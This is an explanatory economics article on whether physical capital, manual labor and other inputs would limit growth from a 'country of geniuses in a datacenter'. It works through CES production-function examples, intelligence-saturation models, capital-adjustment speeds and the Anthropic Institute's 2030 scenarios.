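# Can a Shortage of Capital and Other Inputs Hold Back AI-Driven Growth? The "Country of Geniuses in a Datacenter" Examined

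## The "country of geniuses" claim and what a bottleneck would mean

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes advanced artificial intelligence as millions of copies of one AI system, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in a large computing facility. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the phrase in 2024. The economic question is how much more an economy would produce if it gained so many thinkers at once, and how soon.

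Thinking alone produces rather little, because a new drug also needs laboratories, trial patients and a factory, and a new bridge needs steel, cranes and people on site. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output. If the other inputs stay scarce, adding many thinkers may raise output much less than one would expect from their number. Some researchers argue, however, that the scarcity ends once AI and robots can do all the work, including building more machines.

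### The claim

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that outdoes a Nobel Prize winner in biology, programming, mathematics, engineering, writing and most other relevant fields. It can use every channel available to a person working at a computer, so it can order materials or direct an experiment as well as answer questions. It takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment remotely.

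The hardware that trained the system can then run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based this range on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A million copies do as much thinking in an hour as 10 million people at the low end of the range and 100 million at the high end. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeated the definition, and in it Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. AI workers are running copies that do work a person would otherwise do. They supply cognitive work, which means anything a person could do at a computer.

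Amodei rejected both the view that such a population would transform the world overnight and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. To find a position between them, he used the economic concept of marginal returns. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and which other factors limit progress on it when intelligence is plentiful.

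Amodei listed five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow however clever the experimenter is, and many experiments have to follow one another. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are intrinsically complex, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast of a chaotic system only slightly. The fourth limit is human constraints, which include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs.

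Amodei argues that most of these limits loosen with time. AI might develop a cell-based experiment that replaces a slow animal study, or help to build a larger particle accelerator. He therefore expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around them later, except for physical laws. He thinks AI will probably improve AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect too. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that Amodei gives no argument for AI staying near the level of the best humans for five to ten years. More intelligence would certainly help with limits that clever design can get around, but it would help less with a shortage of equipment such as planes.

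Physical capital, an economy's stock of machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants and chips, is not listed separately among the five. Amodei comes close to it in his air force example and in a remark about the practical limits on building hardware. His main subject is scientific discovery, where a few good ideas may matter more than a large stock of equipment. He says he is less confident about economic growth than about invention because the economy involves so many human constraints.

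### The growth figures at stake

Amodei has broadened the scope of his growth figure. In a 2024 essay, he described annual growth of 20 percent as a "dream scenario" for the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that he had earlier suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent may be possible, and he did not limit this to poor countries. The following month, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), he again gave 10 to 20 percent and ruled out 300 percent. He also worried that growth might reach 50 percent around Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere.

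The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite a narrower range of 10 to 15 percent from another of his interviews that February. They also cite the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which they call "already massive". They stress that this is not a forecast, and argue that double-digit growth requires several demanding assumptions to hold at once. They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

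Surveyed experts expect even less growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

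The same respondents also gave forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2045–49, with a range from 1 to 7 percent, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3 percent. These forecasts are more relevant here than the survey's headline figure because they take AI's capabilities as given. The headline figure depends on what people believed about the pace of AI when the survey closed in February 2026. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of their beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

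The gap between these views is hard to see in annual growth rates because growth compounds. Output that grows at a rate g for 15 years ends at (1 + g)¹⁵ times its starting level. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate that implies.

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Years to double |
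|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median forecast, Karger and colleagues | 1.4 | 28 |
| 4.7% | Within the 4–5% range of Moll and Imas | 2.0 | 15 |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's range | 4.2 | 7 |
| 15% | High end of his narrower range | 8.1 | 5 |
| 16.6% | Rate that gives a tenfold rise | 10 | 4.5 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 | 2.6 |

At 4.7 percent a year, income doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it rises tenfold, which would take US output per person from about $75,000 to $750,000 if the population held steady. Another 15 years at that pace would make the total increase a hundredfold. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income in 15 years requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

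Published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth vary even more widely. Those collected in Cunningham's (2025) *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* range from 0.07 percentage points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Growth of 30 percent a year or more is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in GATE may exceed 20 percent once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and passes 30 percent when that share reaches roughly 50 to 70 percent. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the coming decade. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and judged that none decisively rules it out.

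### How economists describe production

A production function is a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. The best-known textbook version, the Cobb-Douglas function, can be written with round numbers as

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is physical capital, L is labor and A measures how productively the economy combines the two. Let every quantity start at 1. If labor doubles and capital stays put, output rises to 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

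That 52 percent increase from doubling labor is an example of diminishing returns, which means that each extra unit of one input adds less when the others do not grow. A second batch of workers, as large as the original workforce, added 52 percent of the original output. A third batch of the same size adds 42 percent, and a fourth adds 36 percent. Later batches add less because there are fewer machines per worker, not because the workers are less skilled.

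A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to one input. If an economy earns $100 and $60 goes to wages, labor's share is 60 percent. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with competitive markets, each input's share equals its exponent in the production function, so economists can estimate the exponents from the national accounts. The share also approximates the effect of small changes in an input. In this example, 1 percent more labor adds about 0.6 percent to output.

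For large changes, the answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. In the Cobb-Douglas function, σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. In the extreme case σ is zero, as with planes that each need exactly one pilot.

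Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not account for. If an economy grows by 3 percent in a year while labor grows by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, then with the shares above, labor accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1.2, which leaves 1.2 points of TFP growth. This includes the effects of better methods, new products and more sensibly organized work.

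Acemoglu's low estimate is for TFP. According to Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu assumed that current AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If automation saves an average of 27 percent of the labor cost of each task, TFP rises by no more than 0.71 percent over the decade. The calculation is sound for current AI, but a country of geniuses would affect far more than 4.6 percent of tasks, so the estimate is of little use for judging Amodei's case.

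### Speed limits and ceilings

Some bottlenecks only delay a gain, while others limit its final size. Electricity overtook steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy only in 1920, nearly four decades after the first commercial power station opened in 1882, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Amodei thinks most obstacles to AI will likewise only delay its gains. He wrote in 2026 that slow adoption by companies will "merely buy us time", and he told Patel that he expects AI to spread extremely fast, though not infinitely fast.

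A ceiling can be worked out from a production function. Keep the shares of 0.4 and 0.6 at the starting point but lower σ to 0.5, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.4/K + 0.6/L)

Doubling labor now raises output by 43 percent. As labor (L) grows, the term 0.6/L shrinks toward zero, so with capital fixed at 1, output can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times its starting level. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output has no ceiling, though it rises more and more slowly as labor grows.

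The ceiling of 2.5 holds only while the capital stock is fixed. If investors double the capital stock, the ceiling rises to 5. A shortage of capital therefore sets a ceiling at any one moment, but over the years people can build more capital, so the shortage limits how fast the economy can grow. If nobody can make more of an input, the ceiling stays until someone finds a way to do without that input.

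Growth forecasts often blur the difference between a one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting rise in its growth rate. Cunningham illustrates both with an example from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the value the economy produces, output rises by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. After that, the economy remains permanently richer but grows no faster than before. If the more productive workers also speed up innovation and so add one percentage point to annual growth, that effect compounds for as long as it lasts. With both effects, productivity nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third in the baseline.

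A one-time gain can still look like a boom while it arrives. If output climbs to the ceiling of 2.5 times its starting level over 15 years, it grows by 6.3 percent a year, well above anything the US has sustained in recent decades. Growth of 10 percent a year over the same period would raise output 4.2-fold, which exceeds the ceiling. Even with unlimited labor, the capital stock in this example would have to grow by about two thirds to allow that if TFP stayed the same. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent a year would require at least 20 times as much capital.

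## A worked example: ten times as much cognitive work

AI workers supply only cognitive work and cannot drive a van or lay a pipe without robots, so a production function that treats all labor alike overstates what they add. This example splits labor's 60 percent of income into 33 percent for cognitive work and 27 percent for all other work, and leaves 40 percent for capital. It then calculates how output changes if AI raises the amount of cognitive work tenfold. The example is an original illustration with round numbers, and its results are not forecasts.

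### The inputs and the formula

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the same 60–40 split for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive, and those jobs employ 62.4 percent of US workers. This section's example gives cognitive work a slightly smaller share, 55 percent of labor income, because the cognitive group includes nurses and teachers, who do much of their work in person.

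A tenfold rise in cognitive work is within the range Amodei describes. At the speeds he gives, 50 million AI copies would do roughly five to fifty times as much thinking as all Americans in cognitive jobs.

Economists usually write a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (a "CES" function) as

Y = (0.40 K^r + 0.33 S^r + 0.27 M^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is physical capital, S is all cognitive work, whether people or AI workers do it, and M is other labor. The example uses σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues assume for substitution between tasks. In that case r is −1, and the formula simplifies to

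1/Y = 0.40/K + 0.33/S + 0.27/M

Every quantity starts at 1. A tenfold rise in cognitive work shrinks its term from 0.33 to 0.033, but the other two terms still add up to 0.67. Output therefore can't rise above 1/0.67, or 1.49 times its old level, until something else changes. The economists Jones and Tonetti rely on the same property in their model of automation.

### The results

| What else changes | Calculation | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
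|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 / (0.40 + 0.033 + 0.27) | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Capital grows in line with output | 0.60 / (0.033 + 0.27) | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| Cognitive workers move to other work | 1 / (0.40 + 0.033 + 0.1215) | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Workers move and capital grows | 0.60 / (0.033 + 0.1215) | 3.88 | 4.94 |

If nothing else changes, ten times as much cognitive work raises output by 42 percent. Cognitive work becomes so plentiful that its share of income drops from 33 percent to under 5 percent, while capital's share rises to 57 percent.

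Investors have a strong reason to add capital. In this formula, one more unit of capital adds 0.40 × (Y/K)² to output. In a competitive market, that is also capital's rental rate, the cost of using a unit for a year. When output rises to 1.42 and capital stays at 1, the rental rate doubles. Adding capital lowers the rate, which returns to its old level when capital has grown by the same proportion as output. Putting K = Y into the formula gives 0.60/Y = 0.033 + 0.27, so output settles at 1.98, which requires the capital stock to nearly double.

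Workers also have a reason to switch to other work, since before anyone switches, pay for a unit of cognitive work falls to about 2 percent of its old level while pay for other work doubles. Suppose that all the displaced cognitive workers switch, do the other work as well as the people already there, and leave all cognitive work to AI. Other labor then rises to 0.60/0.27, or 2.22 times its starting amount, and its term in the formula shrinks from 0.27 to 0.1215. Output rises to 1.80 with the old capital stock and to 3.88 once capital has caught up.

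A Cobb-Douglas function with the same shares, in which σ is 1, gives larger gains from cognitive work alone. Even if no worker changes jobs, output rises to 10^0.33, or 2.14, at once and to 10^0.55, or 3.55, after capital adjusts. This function has no ceiling on output, so a hundredfold increase in cognitive work would raise output to 12.6 after capital adjusts, compared with 2.20 when σ is 0.5.

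If these gains arrive over 15 years, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, a rise to 1.98 means total growth of about 6.8 percent a year. A rise to 3.88 means 11.7 percent, which is inside Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. So with σ at 0.5, growth can reach Amodei's range only if the capital stock almost quadruples relative to its ordinary path and more than half of the workforce changes occupation.

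### What capital does and what other work does

Capital accounts for much of the delay in this example. Until the capital stock grows, the economy gets less than half of its eventual gain. It gains 42 percent instead of 98 percent if workers stay put, and 80 percent instead of 288 percent if they move.

Once capital has adjusted, the ceiling on output no longer depends on it. With unlimited cognitive work, output is 2.22 × M, where M is the supply of other work. If no cognitive workers move to other work, M is 1 and output stops at 2.22. If they all move, M is 2.22 and output stops at 4.94. More thinkers and machines can raise output further only if they can do some of the other work.

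The two adjustments also reinforce each other. Starting from an output of 1.42, extra capital alone raises output by 39 percent and the movement of workers alone by 27 percent, but together they raise it by 173 percent. If all the cognitive workers move before any new capital arrives, more people share the same machines, and pay for other work falls to about two thirds of its starting level. Once the capital stock has caught up, that pay is three times its starting level.

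Korinek and colleagues find a similar pattern in a much more detailed model. In their extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on them. If the capital stock rises by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate, output is 21 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the average wage is 9 percent lower. If investors instead supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged rental rate, output is 43 percent higher and the average wage is 30 percent higher.

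Some published calculations leave capital out. Epoch AI estimated the effect of automating all remote work, using a function with only remote and non-remote labor. It classified 34 percent of US job tasks as remote and assumed that about half of the displaced workers would move to non-remote tasks. With 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work, US output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises more than tenfold if σ is 10, which Epoch AI considers more likely. Leaving capital out amounts to assuming that the capital stock keeps pace with output, so these figures describe output after capital has caught up. The estimate of more than 7 percent annual growth, which spreads a doubling over ten years, therefore assumes that investors also double the capital stock in those ten years.

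The result also depends on cognitive work's share of labor income. If that share is 34 percent, as Epoch AI's count of tasks would suggest, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output to only 1.44 times its original level after capital adjusts, assuming no workers move between cognitive and other work. If the share is 62.4 percent, which is cognitive occupations' share of employment, output rises to 2.28 times that level.

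Several simplifications make the example too optimistic. It assumes that AI does every cognitive task equally well, so no difficult cognitive work stays scarce. It also assumes that workers who change jobs need no retraining, so a former accountant is immediately as productive as an experienced electrician. It leaves out land and other natural resources in fixed supply. Finally, it includes only one kind of capital and ignores the chips and power plants that AI workers need, which would compete with other investment for money and materials.

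Other simplifications make the example understate output. It holds TFP constant, although some of the new thinkers would presumably invent things, and it includes no robots to do the other work. It also applies a σ of 0.5 to every pair of inputs forever, whereas firms with years to adapt might redesign products and methods to use more of the cheap thinking and less of everything else. The example is more useful for seeing how the limits interact than for predicting output in any particular year.

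### A model of capital and cognition

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a production function with a similar structure:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

The function G combines human cognitive work (H) and AI into one total cognitive input. The function F then combines that input with physical capital, which includes robots and the chips that AI runs on. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital and cognition are complements because every machine needs a person or an AI system to operate it.

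The outcome depends on how AI and people combine inside G. If AI remains a tool that needs a person, human thinking stays scarce however much AI there is. AI's share of income first rises and then shrinks toward zero, and capital and human thinkers divide the rest. If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, people move to the tasks that still need them. Output rises much further than in the first case, but the human tasks eventually limit it, and AI's share again shrinks toward zero.

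If AI can do every essential task, people are no longer necessary for production and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Growth probably accelerates, because investors can accumulate capital, which they can't do with human brains. Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. AI software's share may rise sharply for a while before machines become the scarce input, but in the end the software earns almost nothing.

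With σ below 1, capital's share approaches 100 percent only if the cognitive input keeps growing faster than the capital stock. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case capital's share would settle below 100 percent. In the tenfold example, it rises to 57 percent and falls back to 40 percent once investors have expanded the capital stock to match.

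The model does not treat manual labor separately, which makes a very large difference. If cognitive work receives labor's entire 60 percent in the tenfold example, output rises to 2.17 times its original level with capital fixed and to 10 times after capital adjusts. When other work keeps its 27 percent, output rises to only 1.98 times its original level after capital adjusts. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, which would temporarily favor manual workers. Their model therefore describes an economy with capable robots better than it describes one with only a country of geniuses. It also gives no dates or growth rates, because they built it to compare taxes and transfers and left saving behavior unspecified.

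### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labor economist Ioana Marinescu keep manual work in their model. Their paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) defines "intelligence saturation" as the tendency of extra intelligence to add less and less when physical inputs stay the same. Their later article for general readers, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, gives the example of a baseball batter. A smarter brain would predict the ball's path better, but some balls would still be out of reach or too fast for the batter's muscles.

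Their model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector even though they require a lot of thought. The physical sector uses physical capital and labor, and the intelligence sector uses AI and labor. Workers move freely between the two until wages are equal. Total output is

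Y = (0.20 P^r + 0.80 I^r)^(1/r)

where P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors. Kording and Marinescu set σ between the sectors at 0.6, which makes r about −0.67. Nobody has measured this number directly, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily capital replaces labor in US manufacturing. Inside the intelligence sector, they set σ at 2.2, so AI replaces people there fairly easily.

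If the physical input is fixed, output levels off no matter how fast AI grows. In a simulation by Kording and Marinescu, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the stock of AI doubles every six months, and wages rise quickly and then flatten. Marinescu told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that wages and output growth "eventually hit a strict plateau" in such a case. If the two sectors are substitutes, with σ at 1.33, there is no plateau, and wages can keep rising as long as AI grows.

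Wages may also fall as automation proceeds. When Kording and Marinescu hold the stocks of AI and physical capital constant and gradually automate more intelligence tasks, wages first rise, because cheaper intelligence makes physical work more valuable. Later they fall, because so many people have crowded into physical jobs. The same crowding cuts pay by a third in the tenfold example when workers move before new capital arrives. Doubling the physical capital stock makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher.

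Saturation limits how far intelligence alone can raise output, but the limit can be high if little of the economy is physical. Under Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers, fully automating intelligence tasks raises output nearly sixfold with their starting stock of AI, and unlimited AI raises it about 18-fold, both without new physical capital. These gains are so large because the formula gives the physical sector a weight of only 0.20, which Kording and Marinescu chose to illustrate the rise and fall of wages. Physical capital earns only about 9 percent of income at the start, compared with 40 percent in the tenfold example. With the example's shares and the same σ of 0.6, unlimited cognitive work raises output only 2.4-fold after workers have moved.

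Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence for saturation. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though the cost of computing halved about every two years. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and a US survey from late 2024 found savings of 1.4 percent across all working-age adults. Among the top 3 percent of earners, measured cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises.

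The computing record is the most relevant of these because it covers decades of rapidly falling costs. It fits saturation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. The chatbot studies measured tools that helped people with some of their tasks, so they are weak evidence about AI workers that can do whole jobs. The earnings data compare individuals and do not measure what an economy would gain from a much larger number of capable thinkers.

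The model also assumes that machines cannot profitably replace people in physical work. Kording and Marinescu defend this by noting that robot prices fall much more slowly than AI prices. If robots do improve, they suggest relabeling the two sectors as work that machines can do and work that only people can do. The formula would stay the same, but the limit on output would rise. In the tenfold example, if robots took over half of the other work and became as plentiful as AI workers, the share of work that still needs people would fall from 27 to 13.5 percent. Output could then reach 4.44 times its starting level after capital adjusts, twice the previous limit, even if no worker changed jobs.

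## How fast the capital stock can grow to match

The larger gains in the tenfold example require a capital stock roughly two to four times its old size. Each year's new machines and buildings equal only a small fraction of the existing stock, so reaching that size takes time. How fast the stock grows depends on how much people save, how much money comes from abroad and how long construction takes.

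### From a higher return to more capital

Extra cognitive work makes capital relatively scarce, so its rental rate rises. Korinek and colleagues put the normal US rate at 11.5 percent of the capital's value per year. Wear accounts for 5 points of that, and owners keep the other 6.5 as a net return. In the tenfold example, the rental rate doubles to about 23 percent before any new capital arrives. Wear still costs 5 points, so the net return nearly triples, to about 18 percent.

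A return like that attracts money. Firms reinvest more of their profits, households have more reason to save, and foreigners buy American shares and bonds or build their own plants. Domestic saving and net inflows from abroad together pay for investment. How households will respond is the least certain, because a higher return rewards saving but also lets people reach a given goal by saving less.

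Firms then have to turn the money into usable equipment. They order machines, builders put up the buildings, and technicians connect everything. Next year's capital stock equals this year's, plus completed projects, minus wear.

### The textbook speed of adjustment

Robert Solow's growth model, the standard starting point, assumes that people invest a constant fraction of output. Groth (2014), in *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions*, derives how fast capital then approaches its long-run level. Let k be capital measured relative to the growth of the workforce and its productivity, and let y be output measured the same way. Each year

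change in k = s × y − (n + g + δ) × k

where s is the share of output that people invest, n is population growth, g is productivity growth and δ is depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out. The second term is the investment needed just to keep up. Suppose that n and g add up to 2 percent and δ is 5 percent. The economy then has to invest 7 percent of its capital stock every year to hold k steady. With a capital-output ratio of 3.5, the value in Korinek and colleagues' model, that comes to 24.5 percent of output.

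Now suppose that k is 10 percent below its long-run level. The investment needed to keep up is also 10 percent lower. Output is only about 4 percent lower, because capital's share of income is 40 percent, so actual investment is only 4 percent lower too. The surplus is 6 percent of the 7 percent, or 0.42 percent of the capital stock per year. That closes 4.2 percent of the gap. In general,

speed = (1 − capital share) × (n + g + δ) = 0.6 × 7% = 4.2% of the gap per year

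At this speed, half of the gap is left after 0.693/0.042, or about 16 years, and a quarter after 33 years.

Groth's example uses a capital share of one third and growth of 3 percent, which gives a half-life of 13 years. Based on data from many countries, he considers convergence speeds of 2 to 9 percent a year reasonable, which give half-lives from about 35 years to less than 8. He warns that these estimates may also reflect other processes, such as poorer countries copying technology, so they are only a rough guide to how fast saving alone builds up capital.

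The formula is accurate only for small gaps. It uses the capital share at the long-run level, as *Calculating the Time It Takes to Get Half Way to Steady State* (Dalgaard 2007) also shows. In the tenfold example, the capital share starts at 57 percent, when extra capital is most valuable and the gap is very large, and falls to 40 percent in the long run. Calculating the adjustment year by year, with all the AI workers arriving at the start and investment staying at 24.5 percent of output, gives a slower adjustment than the formula does. If no workers change jobs, half of the extra capital takes about 20 years to arrive.

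After 15 years, output is 1.69 times its ordinary path, compared with 1.98 times if capital were fully in place. If the displaced workers move to other work, it is 2.74 times the ordinary path instead of 3.88. Including ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, total growth averages 5.6 percent a year in the first case instead of 6.8, and 9.1 percent in the second instead of 11.7. With an ordinary rate of investment, even the more favorable case therefore falls below Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent.

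People could choose to invest more. To have all the capital in place after 15 years, they would need to invest about 34 percent of output each year if workers don't move, and about 42 percent if they do.

### What makes the adjustment faster or slower

The saving rate does not appear in the formula for the speed, so a permanently higher rate leaves the percentage of the gap that closes each year unchanged. It does raise the level that capital is heading for, so capital passes any given point sooner. The speed rises if people invest a larger share of output when capital is scarce and cut back as it becomes plentiful. In Groth's more general formula, if the investment share falls by 3 percent for every 10 percent increase in capital, the economy closes 6.3 percent of the gap each year and the half-life drops to 11 years.

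Foreign investment can shorten the wait much more. Investors abroad could supply a small country with as much capital as it wanted at the going world return, so the only delay would be construction. The United States is too large for this to hold fully. AI would also raise the demand for capital in other countries, and the world as a whole must fund its investment from its own saving.

Short-lived equipment adjusts faster than buildings. If a fifth of a type of equipment wears out each year, the same formula implies that 13 percent of the gap closes each year (0.6 × 22 percent), so half the gap closes in about five years. But maintaining a given value of such equipment takes about three times as much investment each year as maintaining the same value of average capital.

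Construction time, however, slows the growth of the capital stock. A plant that takes three years to build produces nothing until it opens. Firms also face adjustment costs, the extra expense of investing quickly. They pay more for rush orders and overtime, and installing new machines disrupts existing production. These costs usually rise faster than the pace of investment, so a firm that wants to double its capacity will often spread the work over several years. If every firm expands at once, some of their spending only raises the prices of equipment and construction.

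### The supply of capital in the long run

The simplest growth models with forward-looking savers put no limit on how much capital people will eventually supply. They treat the economy as one family that lives forever. Whenever the return on capital exceeds the rate at which this family discounts the future, it saves until the extra capital pushes the return back down, so a new technology can raise the return only temporarily.

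Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, assume instead that fortunes do not last. In their model every household has a small chance each year, 4.5 percent in their numerical example, of losing or using up all its wealth. This stands in for events such as a death without heirs, a failed business or an heir who spends everything. Afterward the household starts again with only its wages, so the population must constantly rebuild the capital stock out of income. In an economy without long-run growth, the return that persuades them to do so is

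r = ρ + p × θ × a

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, θ is people's reluctance to let their consumption vary over time, and a is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises capital's share, so it also raises the return permanently. People hold more wealth than before, but less than they would if the supply were unlimited.

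For illustration, Moll and colleagues assume that automation caused the entire rise in the US capital share between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5 to 43 percent. In their model, the net return rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent and the capital-output ratio rises by 15 percent, compared with 25 percent if the supply of capital were unlimited. They also estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on safe government debt fell. A limited supply of capital could explain this rise, but so could other changes, such as growing market power.

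The result is different in some models. In one case in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation makes the capital stock 63 percent larger than it would otherwise be, and capital becomes so abundant that its return can fall.

Economists summarize the response with the capital supply elasticity (ε), the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rental rate rises by 1 percent. Moll and colleagues instead measure the response to the net return, and in their calibration an increase of one percentage point eventually raises the capital stock by about 50 percent. A percentage point is about 8.7 percent of an 11.5 percent rental rate, so their figure corresponds to an ε of about 6. They call this conservative for their purposes, since much of the evidence suggests that supply is less responsive. The capital stock takes decades to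 reach this long-run level.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use this supply rule in the most detailed published calculation of how capital would affect AI's gains by 2030. Their model splits the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into many instances, such as reviewing one particular contract. Either labor or capital performs each instance, depending on which is cheaper. AI counts as capital, so it may review some contracts while people review the others. Different instances are complements, as in the tenfold example.

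In the model, ε alone determines how far capital rises above its path without AI when the rental rate goes up. Korinek and colleagues set ε at 3, half the value that follows from Moll and colleagues' work, because capital will not have time to respond fully by 2030. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would produce a lower value, but they chose a higher one because much of the capital that automates cognitive work is compute, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. They say the value is a judgment and has not been measured.

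The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one. The first two rows of the table weight tasks by the wages paid for them before AI.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
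| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, relative to no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
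| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use. Running the answers through the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Faster research contributes very little by 2030 in any scenario.

The capital stock rises by more than GDP in every case, mostly because automation moves work from people to machines. When a firm automates a job that used to cost $100 in wages, it starts paying for capital instead, even if the saving is small. In the substantial scenario, the model's approximate formula implies that firms would want about 17 percent more capital at an unchanged rental rate. About 5 points of that come from higher output and the other 12 from the switch from people to machines. Because the supply of capital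 is limited, the rental rate rises and firms use only 14 percent more.

Korinek and colleagues then ran the extreme scenario again with other values of ε.

| ε | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock | Net return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | +33.5% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +32.4% | +9.7% | +56.3% | 8.3% |
| 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% | +67.1% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | +82.2% | 6.5% |

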